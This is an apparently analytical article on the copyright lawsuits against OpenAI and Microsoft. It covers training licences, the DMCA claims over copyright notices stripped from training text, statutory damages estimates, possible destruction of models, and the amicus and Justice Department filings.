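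Some deals fit the first explanation. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI and then settled in return for a commercial deal, so what OpenAI got was partly the end of a lawsuit. Meta's deal with Condé Nast is harder to classify, because Meta had already won *Kadrey* but other plaintiffs with better evidence could still sue.

The HarperCollins deal is the best example for the authors, because it covers training but not live display. HarperCollins had not sued Microsoft. The licence also reportedly limited the model to repeating 200 consecutive words or 5 percent of a book's text, so Microsoft was not buying the right to show readers the books. Microsoft may have wanted clean digital copies or protection from future suits. But clean copies are part of what a publisher has to sell, and OpenAI got its copies from LibGen. The deal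 therefore supports a narrower claim than the authors make, that OpenAI should have paid for the books it downloaded, even if it could train on them without a licence.

If the price of a training licence includes protection from lawsuits, it depends partly on how judges rule. If Judge Stein holds that training is fair use, developers will have less reason to pay for that protection, and licence prices will probably fall. Developers would still have reason to pay for access to paywalled or very recent articles.

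### Whether developers could license enough text

OpenAI says each work is such a tiny part of its training data that negotiating for it would cost far more than it is worth. Microsoft adds that a developer would need works by millions of authors, many of them hard to identify, and that nobody has a settled way to value a piece of training data.

They are right that each contribution is small. *A Game of Thrones*, at about 407,000 tokens, would be about one part in 44 million of an 18-trillion-token training set.

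At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 per book for three years, licensing the 212 books in the authors' case would cost roughly $1.06 million, which OpenAI could easily pay. A million books would cost $5 billion. A book of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens, so the price is nearly 4 cents per token. At that rate, 18 trillion tokens would cost about $675 billion, so no developer could pay for all its training text at the price of books.

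That doesn't show that developers couldn't pay for books and newspapers. Most text on the web was never for sale, and the fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the works in the suit. Judge Stein could find that OpenAI harmed a market for the Times's archive without finding that one exists for every forum comment.

Microsoft's main authority on this point, *Cambridge University Press v. Patton* (2014), looked at individual works. Publishers had sued over book excerpts that Georgia State University posted for its students, and the Eleventh Circuit considered whether a convenient, reasonably priced licence was available for a particular excerpt. Under that approach, Stein would ask whether OpenAI could have licensed the Times's articles, rather than the whole internet. One company, the Times, owns more than six million of them and negotiated with OpenAI for months in 2023 before suing.

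OpenAI also relies on *White v. West*, in which a judge found no potential market for licensing lawyers' briefs because the transaction costs would be too high. But nobody had ever offered to license the briefs in that case, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft have both bought licences from publishers.

Licensing work from individual authors is harder than licensing it from a newspaper. HarperCollins had to ask each author to agree, which takes work but shows that one publisher can negotiate for many writers. Collective licences could reduce that work further. The authors point out that the Copyright Clearance Center, whose photocopying licences mattered so much in *Texaco*, now offers AI licences. However, the AI rights it first added to its corporate licence in 2024 covered only companies' internal use. In 2025 it announced a separate licence for training models that serve outside customers. News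 publishers are also organizing. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Times had joined a group that is setting standards for how AI companies use and pay for news.

Microsoft warns that only the largest companies could afford a licensing requirement. The Justice Department says the same in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*. The concern is serious for start-ups, but it is a weak excuse for Microsoft because Microsoft is one of the largest companies.

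### Whether news and books are worth more than other text

The plaintiffs also argue that a developer gets more from their work than from ordinary web pages, which Microsoft disputes. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 supports the plaintiffs to some extent. WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, made up about 4 percent of the available tokens but 22 percent of the training text. OpenAI explained that it sampled more often from datasets it considered higher quality. Kint (2026), in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, an article from the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, cites the publishers' claim that OpenAI built WebText to favour pages that people had selected.

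The two LibGen collections together supplied another 16 percent of GPT-3's training text. Each book was a tiny part of that text, but the books' combined share matters for a collective licence, which would be priced for the group. The figures don't show that news articles in particular were valuable, since Reddit users link to many other things.

PPC Land reports that the Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 per work. Amazon's reported fee is about 1 percent of that yearly spending, which shows how little AI licences contribute at current prices. The cost of producing the works doesn't measure market harm, however.

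According to Kint, the publishers describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Every AI company benefits if reliable journalism survives, but each does better by taking it for free while others pay. If ten companies paid what Amazon reportedly pays, together they would cover 10 to 12.5 percent of the Times's costs. Any one of them could stop paying, save at least $20 million a year and still have almost the same journalism to use. This argument is relevant to the legal test because the fourth fair use factor covers widespread copying. But critics and parodists also have an incentive to let others pay, and the law doesn't require them to buy licences for fair uses.

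## Removed copyright notices and the damages at stake

A news article on the web usually appears with its author's name, a title and a copyright notice. The publishers say OpenAI removed this copyright management information when it turned their pages into training text. Section 1202(b)(1) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids such removal in some circumstances, and violations carry separate damages. The claim is weaker than the one over copying, but it could greatly increase what OpenAI owes if it loses.

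### What the publishers have to prove

Section 1202 forbids intentionally removing or altering a work's copyright management information. Bersh (2026), in the Stanford Law Review note *Beyond Infringement*, describes the section more broadly, as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy that information too. Under the statute's wording, it is less clear whether a company breaks the rule by copying the body of an article without the byline.

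According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the publishers must show four things: that they attached the information to their articles, that OpenAI removed or altered it, that the removal was intentional, and that OpenAI had reasonable grounds to know it would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement. For its own motion, OpenAI accepts that the publishers attached the information to some articles and that its software didn't always keep it.

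PPC Land reports that the publishers want Judge Stein to rule that they have proved three elements, but doesn't name them. The element they leave for trial is probably OpenAI's state of mind, since judges are reluctant to decide what someone intended or knew without a jury.

In an April 2025 opinion for the Southern District of New York, Stein dismissed a separate claim about distributing copies without their copyright information. He held that the law requires a nearly identical copy, while the ChatGPT outputs in the complaints were excerpts, many of which stopped mid-sentence. The removal claim largely avoids that problem because it concerns the training text, which contained much more of each article.

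### How a web page becomes training text

The file behind a web page contains thousands of lines of code. The author and title may be in hidden fields, or in code that tells a browser to display a byline. OpenAI says a model trained on such files would mostly produce more code, so it ran scripts to extract the readable text.

Suppose a page has a menu of 40 links, the words "By Jane Smith", an 800-word article and a footer with a copyright notice among more links. A simple extractor might keep only blocks with a lot of text and few links. It would keep the article and drop the menu, but it could also drop the byline because it is short and the copyright notice because it is surrounded by links.

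OpenAI says its code finds useful text to keep instead of looking for information to delete. But the publishers say OpenAI built its WebText dataset with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that were publicly known to remove copyright notices. The paper that introduced Dragnet, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v. OpenAI and Microsoft* (2025), lists "copyright notices" along with menus and advertising as material to separate from the main content.

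The Center for Investigative Reporting alleges that OpenAI chose not to extract authors and titles with the Newspaper program because Dragnet usually couldn't extract them and OpenAI wanted consistent results. If the evidence supports this, some bylines are missing because OpenAI chose to leave them out, not because the software failed to find them.

These details explain why Stein kept the Center's and the Daily News group's removal claims but not the first version of the Times's claim. The Times had argued that OpenAI must have removed bylines before training because ChatGPT's outputs lacked them. Stein pointed out that the outputs were only excerpts. A model trained on an article with its byline could still repeat a paragraph from the middle without it.

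### If training is fair use

OpenAI's broadest defence is that it removed the notices as a step in training, and that if training is fair use, there was no infringement for the removal to aid or conceal. In *Kadrey*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a similar claim over removed notices, reasoning that Congress would hardly have excused a fair user from copyright liability but made the same person liable for removing "some boilerplate".

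This makes sense for training, but ChatGPT's outputs could infringe even if the training was lawful. The publishers could then argue that the missing notices helped to hide that infringement. OpenAI would need its other defences to answer that argument.

If Stein rules that training was not fair use, OpenAI's description of text extraction as "an essential step" in pretraining would hurt its defense. The statute covers removal that facilitates infringement as well as removal that conceals it, and a step essential to infringing training presumably facilitated it. The publishers would still have to prove that the removal was intentional.

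### Whether the removal was intentional

OpenAI argues that knowing a script will drop bylines is different from intending to remove them. It points out that the statute requires the removal to be done "intentionally" but sets a weaker standard, reasonable grounds to know, for the effect on infringement. A 1995 bill would have forbidden people to "knowingly" remove the information, but Congress later chose the stricter word "intentionally."

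OpenAI's main authority is the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (2026). Three people had uploaded 337 of Elliot McGucken's photographs to Shutterstock, a marketplace for stock images, without his permission. Shutterstock automatically removed the metadata from every image it received. The company said it did so mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information, and McGucken had no evidence to the contrary. The court upheld summary judgment for Shutterstock on the claim over the removed metadata.

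The decision binds Stein, but it fits OpenAI's case less closely than OpenAI suggests. The court applied the test for distributing works from which someone has removed copyright information, which depends on what the distributor knew. It did not analyse the word "intentionally" in the section the publishers rely on. The court also found no evidence that Shutterstock knew the photographer had not consented to the removal. OpenAI took articles from the web without asking the publishers, so it would find it harder to claim it thought they had consented.

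*Beaulier v. Meta*, which California trial judge Charles Breyer decided nine days before OpenAI filed its motion, is closer on the facts. The artist Austin Beaulier had published 3D models online with licence terms and a "NoAI" tag. He accused Meta of removing this information when it converted the models into training data. Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that Breyer found that Meta had reason to know it was removing the information, but dismissed the claim because the loss looked like an "unintended side effect" of converting the files. According to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026), Breyer gave Beaulier 21 days to amend his complaint.

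Stein had reached a different result at the same stage of the New York cases. He held that the publishers had adequately alleged intent by claiming that programs designed to remove the information were used, and that staff would know what the programs did. He noted that courts in the Second Circuit are lenient about allegations of intent in a complaint, but the publishers now need evidence.

OpenAI probably has the better argument on intent. Even by the Center's account, OpenAI dropped authors and titles for consistency between two programs. The publishers can answer that deliberately discarding bylines is intentional removal, whatever the reason. That reading is plausible, and if Stein adopts it, the choice the Center describes could be enough to send the claim to a jury. If the statute instead requires that OpenAI acted for the purpose of removing the information, the publishers will need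 stronger evidence, such as a message showing that an employee wanted the notices gone.

### Whether the removal hid anything

The publishers also say that if OpenAI had kept the notices, ChatGPT would have repeated them along with the articles, and users would have known who owned the text. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT almost never repeats articles, and that when it does, the source is usually obvious. Its expert reviewed all 68 alleged cases of regurgitation in the two sides' opening expert reports, which covered 108 million conversations. He concluded that a user would have recognized the source in 63 of them. OpenAI says the publishers did not rebut this finding.

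That leaves five outputs whose source might not have been obvious. Five is very few, but the legal question is what OpenAI had reason to expect when it removed the information. It built WebText years before anyone used ChatGPT, so the 68 outputs are only indirect evidence of what it had reason to expect.

The publishers' extraction tests don't help them much on the claim about removed copyright notices. Their experts usually had to give a model the article's title, its author or part of its text to make it repeat the article, and someone who already has the article knows where it came from.

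OpenAI also says that no expert tested whether a model trained with the notices would reproduce them correctly. Such a model might just as easily attach the wrong byline to a passage, or none. The lack of a test weakens the publishers' case, because they could have trained two small models on the same articles, one with bylines and one without, and compared the outputs.

The law is more favourable to the publishers on the question of whose infringement the removal must conceal. In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), BuzzFeed published a photograph and replaced the photographer's credit with a false one. The law firm Finnegan explains that the Second Circuit held BuzzFeed liable because the false credit implied that BuzzFeed had permission, which hid its own infringement. The publishers therefore don't have to show that OpenAI helped anyone else to infringe. But the public never saw OpenAI's training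 files, unlike BuzzFeed's false credit.

### The appeal over standing

Another case could end the removal claim before Stein reaches these questions. Raw Story and AlterNet, two news sites, sued OpenAI only over removal. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon, who sits in the same court as Stein, dismissed their suit because they had not shown a concrete injury, which the Constitution requires for a federal lawsuit. Stein disagreed in April 2025, holding that removing the information injures an author's property in much the same way as copyright infringement.

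Raw Story appealed, and the Second Circuit heard the case in March 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World described the panel as sceptical of OpenAI's position. OpenAI's chronology of the litigation lists the 2024 dismissal but no decision on the appeal. A ruling for OpenAI could also defeat the publishers' claim, at least where they rely on the removal of copyright notices from training files that nobody outside the company saw.

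### How statutory damages work

The New York Times (2026) said in a proposed complaint in June that OpenAI and Microsoft owe "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages". Actual damages compensate a copyright owner for its losses, and the owner can also claim the infringer's profits from the copying. Both would be hard to prove, because nobody can easily say how much money the publishers lost from the copying or how much of ChatGPT's revenue comes from their articles.

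Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act lets a copyright owner instead choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving any loss. The owner gets one award per work however many times the defendant copied it. If OpenAI trained all seven models on the same article, the owner would still get one award for that article.

A copyright owner can generally recover statutory damages for infringement only if it registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. The Times says it owns more than 10 million registered works, so it has probably met this condition for most of its articles. Small online outlets are less likely to have registered their articles.

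Infringement is wilful if the copier knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. OpenAI can argue that it reasonably believed training was fair use, and the two California rulings support that argument, even though they came after it had trained the seven models. The argument would be harder to make for the LibGen downloads if the jury believes that employees knew the site was illegal.

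### Articles or newspaper issues

The publishers want Stein to rule that each article counts as one work. The alternative is to count each newspaper issue as one, because Section 504(c) treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work. The Times says it publishes more than 250 articles a day on average. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages for a day's articles would be at least $187,500 if each counted separately, and $750 if they counted as one issue.

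The Times's 6,030,928 articles in the case span 1928 to 2024. One issue a day for those 97 years would be about 35,400 issues, or roughly one for every 170 articles.

| Damages per work | Counted by article | Counted by issue |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $4.5 billion | $27 million |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $181 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $150,000, the wilful maximum | $905 billion | $5.3 billion |

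These totals assume that the defendants infringed every article, that the Times registered each in time, and that all came from a daily issue. The first assumption is doubtful, since OpenAI says there is no evidence that it trained on more than about 58 percent of the articles in the news cases. If the same share applied to the Times, the minimum total, counted by article, would fall to about $2.6 billion.

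The minimum matters most because a jury can't award less. It equals roughly one year of Amazon's reported licence fee to the Times if counted by issue, and about 180 to 225 years of that fee if counted by article.

Second Circuit law favours OpenAI for articles that appeared only in print. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), a distributor sold two songwriters' albums without authority. The court allowed one damages award per album because the songwriters had issued the songs together, and it refused an exception for songs that had economic value on their own. The Copyright Act also lists a periodical issue as an example of a collective work, which is a type of compilation.

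The publishers have a better argument for articles on the web. In *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), the same court allowed separate awards for songs that record companies had sold individually as well as on albums. A newspaper puts each online article on its own page, where a reader can open it without seeing the rest of that day's paper.

But about two-thirds of the Times's articles in the case date from before 1981, long before it had a website. The Times now offers old articles individually in its online archive, so it could argue that it has issued them separately. Stein would have to decide whether putting a 1941 article online changes how the law counts it. If he counted the pre-1981 articles by issue and the roughly two million later ones individually, the minimum damages would still be about $1.5 billion.

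Each novel is plainly one work, so the books raise no dispute over counting. Damages for the 212 books would be between $159,000 and $6.4 million at the ordinary rates, or up to $31.8 million if the infringement was wilful. The authors' case becomes much more expensive for OpenAI only if Stein certifies a class. At $750 each, a million books would cost OpenAI $750 million.

### Damages for removed information

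The removal claim has a higher minimum. Section 1203 of the DMCA sets statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation and does not require registration. If OpenAI had removed copyright information from every Times article in the case, and each removal were a violation, the minimum would be about $15 billion. The Second Circuit upheld awards for both infringement and removal in *Mango*, so the publishers could seek damages for removal in addition to their copyright damages.

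OpenAI could argue that running one script over a dataset is a single violation, however many articles the dataset contains. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a Pennsylvania trial court counted violations by the news agency's own acts of distribution, not by the number of subscribers who received the photograph. The ruling helps OpenAI argue against counting violations by the number of ChatGPT users, but it doesn't settle whether processing a million articles is one act or a million.

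A judge can also reduce an award so disproportionate that it violates the constitutional right to due process. The Second Circuit has recognized that adding up minimum statutory damages across a large class could raise that problem. A jury would normally set the amount within the statutory range, so the final sum would be undecided even if the publishers won completely on September's motions.

### Destroying models and training data

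In its original complaint, The Times also asked for an order stopping the infringement and for the destruction of all GPT and other language models and training sets that incorporate its work. Section 503 of the Copyright Act allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies, and of articles used to make them, as part of a final judgment. Stein could not order destruction just by granting the publishers' motion on liability.

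The statute allows the judge to order a model destroyed but does not require it. To get an injunction, the publishers would have to show that money is not enough to compensate them, and the licences they have signed suggest that it often is. Destroying an entire model over the passages it memorized would eliminate much that has nothing to do with newspapers.

The seven models are no longer OpenAI's best, so losing them would harm OpenAI far less than it would have in 2023. An order to destroy the training sets could be more disruptive if OpenAI still uses the same text to build new models. A requirement to destroy only pirated book files, like the one in Anthropic's settlement, would have little effect on OpenAI if it has already deleted its LibGen copies, as the authors say.

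## What the US government and other outside parties told the court

People and organizations outside a lawsuit can try to persuade the judge, usually by filing an amicus ("friend of the court") brief, which a trial judge may accept or refuse. The federal government doesn't need permission. A statute known as Section 517 lets the Justice Department file a statement of interest in any case that touches the government's interests, according to *IP Hot Topic*, a note from the law firm Sterne Kessler.

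Judge Stein doesn't have to follow either kind of filing, but he can adopt any argument that convinces him. Factual claims in these filings are not evidence, so a trade group can't create a dispute for a jury by saying that licensing would be cheap or would ruin start-ups.

A judge will probably read the government's views more closely than a trade group's, but the side the government supports doesn't always win. In *Google v. Oracle*, government lawyers argued that Google's copying was not fair use, and the Supreme Court ruled for Google. The Justice Department now relies on that decision to support OpenAI. In *Warhol*, government lawyers supported the photographer, and she won.

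### The Justice Department's legal argument

The U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) on 1 September 2026, three days before the summary judgment motions. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reported that the statement appeared to be the government's first filing in the AI training cases. The department's lawyers ask Stein to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted text violates copyright law. They discuss only the Times and OpenAI by name, but say the same reasoning applies to the other parties, including the book authors.

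Their argument depends on judging each use of a work separately. They distinguish collecting data, training on it and producing answers, and address only training. They say a developer copies text during training to learn statistical patterns from it, and the public sees nothing, so training can't replace an article or a book. By their reasoning, if ChatGPT later repeats a Times story, a judge should assess that answer as a different use.

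The department uses the same distinction to attack market dilution. It says Judge Chhabria was wrong in *Kadrey* to treat training and the competing books that people might later write with the model as one use. Its example is Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department argues that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have been liable to Hemingway every time she published something. This overstates Chhabria's position, which depended on the scale at which machines can write.

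The department also applies its distinction unevenly. When it describes the benefits of training, it counts what people do with the finished model, such as translating a text or writing a film script. When it discusses harm, it says future outputs are irrelevant to training. If the benefits of outputs count in favour of training, their harms should be able to count against it. The department separately argues that competition from text that copies no protected expression is never the relevant kind of harm. That argument avoids the inconsistency, but it requires Stein to decide whether dilution counts.

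### National security and competition

The department also argues that a ruling against OpenAI would damage the country. It says the military and intelligence agencies need AI, and that rules making AI much harder to develop would help "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered". It adds that requiring licences would put American companies behind competitors in countries that don't consistently respect American intellectual property. It doesn't name the countries or estimate how far licensing would set American developers back.

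In the same footnote, the department takes no position on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible. Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, has called the government's argument muddled, according to *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026). The department could consistently say that licensing is possible but harmful. But without an idea of what licensing would cost, it has little basis for saying how harmful it would be.

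It also objects to who would receive the money, calling licensing requirements large subsidies for "old mainstream media companies". The Times would benefit most from fees based on the number of articles, but the plaintiffs also include The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which are much smaller.

Stein can consider some of these points, because the Supreme Court said in *Google v. Oracle* that the fourth fair use factor can include the public benefits of copying. The Court asked whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with creative expression. The department's claim that models help people write stories and songs is more relevant to that question than its claim about weapons.

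### What the Justice Department left open

The department doesn't mention LibGen or pirated books in its statement. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case, Warns AI Training Restrictions Threaten*, another law firm's note, warns developers that how they acquire their data remains a separate risk. The statement's wording could mislead readers on this point because the department uses "pre-training" to mean collecting data, while OpenAI uses it to mean the training that follows. The department's support for training therefore doesn't extend to collecting the data.

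The government's method of separating uses could even help the authors. If Stein accepts it, he would have a reason to judge the LibGen downloads separately from the training, as they want.

The department doesn't discuss whether ChatGPT or Copilot may fetch live articles, but it says publishers can sell developers access to real-time and paywalled material regardless of how the court rules on training. It accepts that outputs reproducing a copyrighted work may not be transformative, but argues that "a tiny sliver" of such outputs would not justify massive liability for outputs in general, and still less for training.

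When a company infringes a copyright on the government's behalf and with its consent, the owner can sue only the government. The department says it is not claiming that this happened here, so OpenAI and Microsoft remain the proper defendants.

The publishers filed a 21-page response on 28 September. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), they want Stein to give the statement no weight because the department ignored the case record and the views of the Copyright Office. They are right that the department used little of the record. It wrote before either side had filed its summary judgment evidence, and it relied mainly on the Times's complaint and one of Stein's earlier opinions to describe how OpenAI's models work. That is a good reason to discount what the department says about harm to the publishers, but not its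 reading of *Google Books*.

### The Copyright Office's report

The US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress. In May 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI and copyright, it released *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*. The report concluded that training involves several acts that could infringe copyright, according to MediaPost's *News Media Alliance Applauds U.S. Copyright Office's Report On Gen AI Training*.

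The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not, depending on the sources and on what the model does.

| Issue | Copyright Office, May 2025 | Justice Department, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of training | Often transformative, but how far depends on what the model is used for | "Extraordinarily transformative", whatever the model later produces |
| Competition from text that copies nothing protected | Can count as harm | Cannot count as harm |
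| Licensing | Lost fees weigh against fair use where licences are available or likely to be | Required licences would hamper innovation; no position on feasibility |
| Pirated sources | Knowing use weighs against fair use but doesn't decide the question | Not addressed |
| Fetching articles to answer questions | Less likely than training to be transformative | Not addressed |

The Office acknowledged that its position on dilution went beyond earlier cases. It reasoned that Section 107 refers to the effect on the potential market without limiting the kind of effect, and that the speed and scale at which AI systems generate text threatened the markets for the works used in training. Chhabria developed a similar argument in *Kadrey* the following month.

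The report was a prepublication version, but the Office said it expected no substantive changes in the final one. President Trump fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, the day after the report's release. The timing led people to suspect, but does not prove, that he fired her because of the report. Perlmutter sued, and an appeals court let her keep working during the lawsuit. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Justice Department was still citing the May 2025 version in September 2026.

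The Justice Department calls Perlmutter's reasoning on dilution "threadbare" and says it deserves no deference. It cites *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to federal agencies. By the same principle, Stein owes the department no deference either. Fischer and Flynn report that the department's filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, so it probably doesn't reflect either office's expertise.

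Stein therefore has two conflicting federal opinions and can follow either or neither. The Office studied the subject for longer and considered more of the questions in this case. The department had the advantage of writing after the two California rulings and dealt more directly with the Second Circuit's statements about substitution.

### Briefs for the publishers and authors

*Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese, 2026) counts 52 amicus briefs filed by the 30 October deadline: 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. *Majority of 'In Re* (Harfield, 2026), a post for the Copyright Alliance, which filed on the plaintiffs' side, says a majority of the briefs supported copyright owners. By Albanese's count, exactly half did, or 59 percent of those that took a side. Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs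 on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). His approval means only that he will consider the briefs.

The plaintiffs' supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guilds, the free-expression group PEN America and the main trade groups for record companies and music publishers. The filmmaker Ken Burns, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the former Google news executive Jim Albrecht also joined supporting briefs. So did ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom founded in 2007, which does not fit well with the Justice Department's description of old mainstream media.

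The Association of American Publishers and several other groups argue in a joint filing that fair use should not excuse unpaid copying where licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". Otherwise, they say, value moves from the people who paid to create the works to an industry that took none of the risk. The licensing argument is a good answer to the claim that developers had no practical way to pay, at least for books and newspapers, but its legal force depends on whether Stein finds the training transformative. One of the groups, the Copyright Clearance Center, sells AI licences and would gain directly from a ruling that developers need them.

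The publishers' groups also dispute the claim that training uses only unprotected patterns. In August, the News/Media Alliance and two associations of book and journal publishers argued in a similar case, *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, that the developers had copied books for their expressive content. This argument is strongest where a model can reproduce long passages, as one did with *A Game of Thrones*.

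Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and writers, and the Human Consent Foundation filed a brief, and the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh joined it. They said they were not advocating any outcome, but they argued that training licences are workable, which Hendrix points out favours the plaintiffs.

### Briefs for OpenAI and Microsoft

The defendants' supporters include technology trade groups, the digital rights organizations Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), and Authors Alliance, a writers' group that favours broader fair use. The American Council of the Blind filed jointly with two library associations and two technology trade groups. Microsoft is a member of one of those trade groups, the Business Software Alliance. Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, also filed. So did Midjourney and Runway, which build image and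 video generators and would benefit from a broad ruling that training is lawful.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association calls training "among the most clearly transformative uses" that a court has considered. In a passage that Rijo quotes, it argues that developers analyse the works rather than copy them for anyone to read. Alsup and Chhabria largely accepted this reasoning, but it doesn't address the Third Circuit's focus on the finished product in the Ross case.

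Other supporters worry about who could afford to build models. In its public writing on AI and copyright, the EFF argues that stronger copyright gives the most powerful companies more control, and that restricting training threatens everyone's freedom to learn from existing works. The first argument resembles Microsoft's warning that only the largest companies could afford to comply with a licensing requirement.

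Several law professors address dilution. Edward Lee, who filed with Rebecca Tushnet, has argued that a genre is an idea nobody can own, so a new book does no relevant harm merely by competing in the same genre. The Justice Department cites his article on dilution. Lee also runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, so its readers should know he has taken a position in this case.

Matthew Sag raises a different objection, that individual copyrights are a poor fit for the collective harm that dilution describes. Each author owns rights in particular books, but the feared flood of AI-generated works comes from training on millions of works together. This is one of the better arguments against dilution, though the fourth fair use factor already covers the effects of widespread copying, which partly answers it.

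### OpenAI's campaign and the neutral briefs

On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive filings under the title "Fair use benefits everyone". The filings included the Justice Department's statement and briefs from writers such as Kevin Kelly and the journalist Ron Suskind. More briefs opposed OpenAI than supported it, but Rijo notes that the post does not give the total number of briefs or mention any that support the publishers.

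OpenAI also promotes the post on its page about the lawsuit, where it accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday at the expense of progress". OpenAI says the case is not about human authorship versus AI. Support from individual authors helps it make that point to the public, although the largest writers' organizations taking part back the Times.

OpenAI also quoted Sag in the post, but Hendrix lists him as supporting neither party. Most of his brief favours OpenAI. He calls the training highly transformative and says licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. On pirated books, however, he would not treat OpenAI's downloads as a separate use, but says lawful access may be relevant to the fourth factor in appropriate circumstances. That would let Stein count the unpaid copies against OpenAI without holding that each download was itself an infringement.

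OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which had asked on 29 October for permission to file in support of neither party. The foundation agrees that training was probably fair use, but says fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not.
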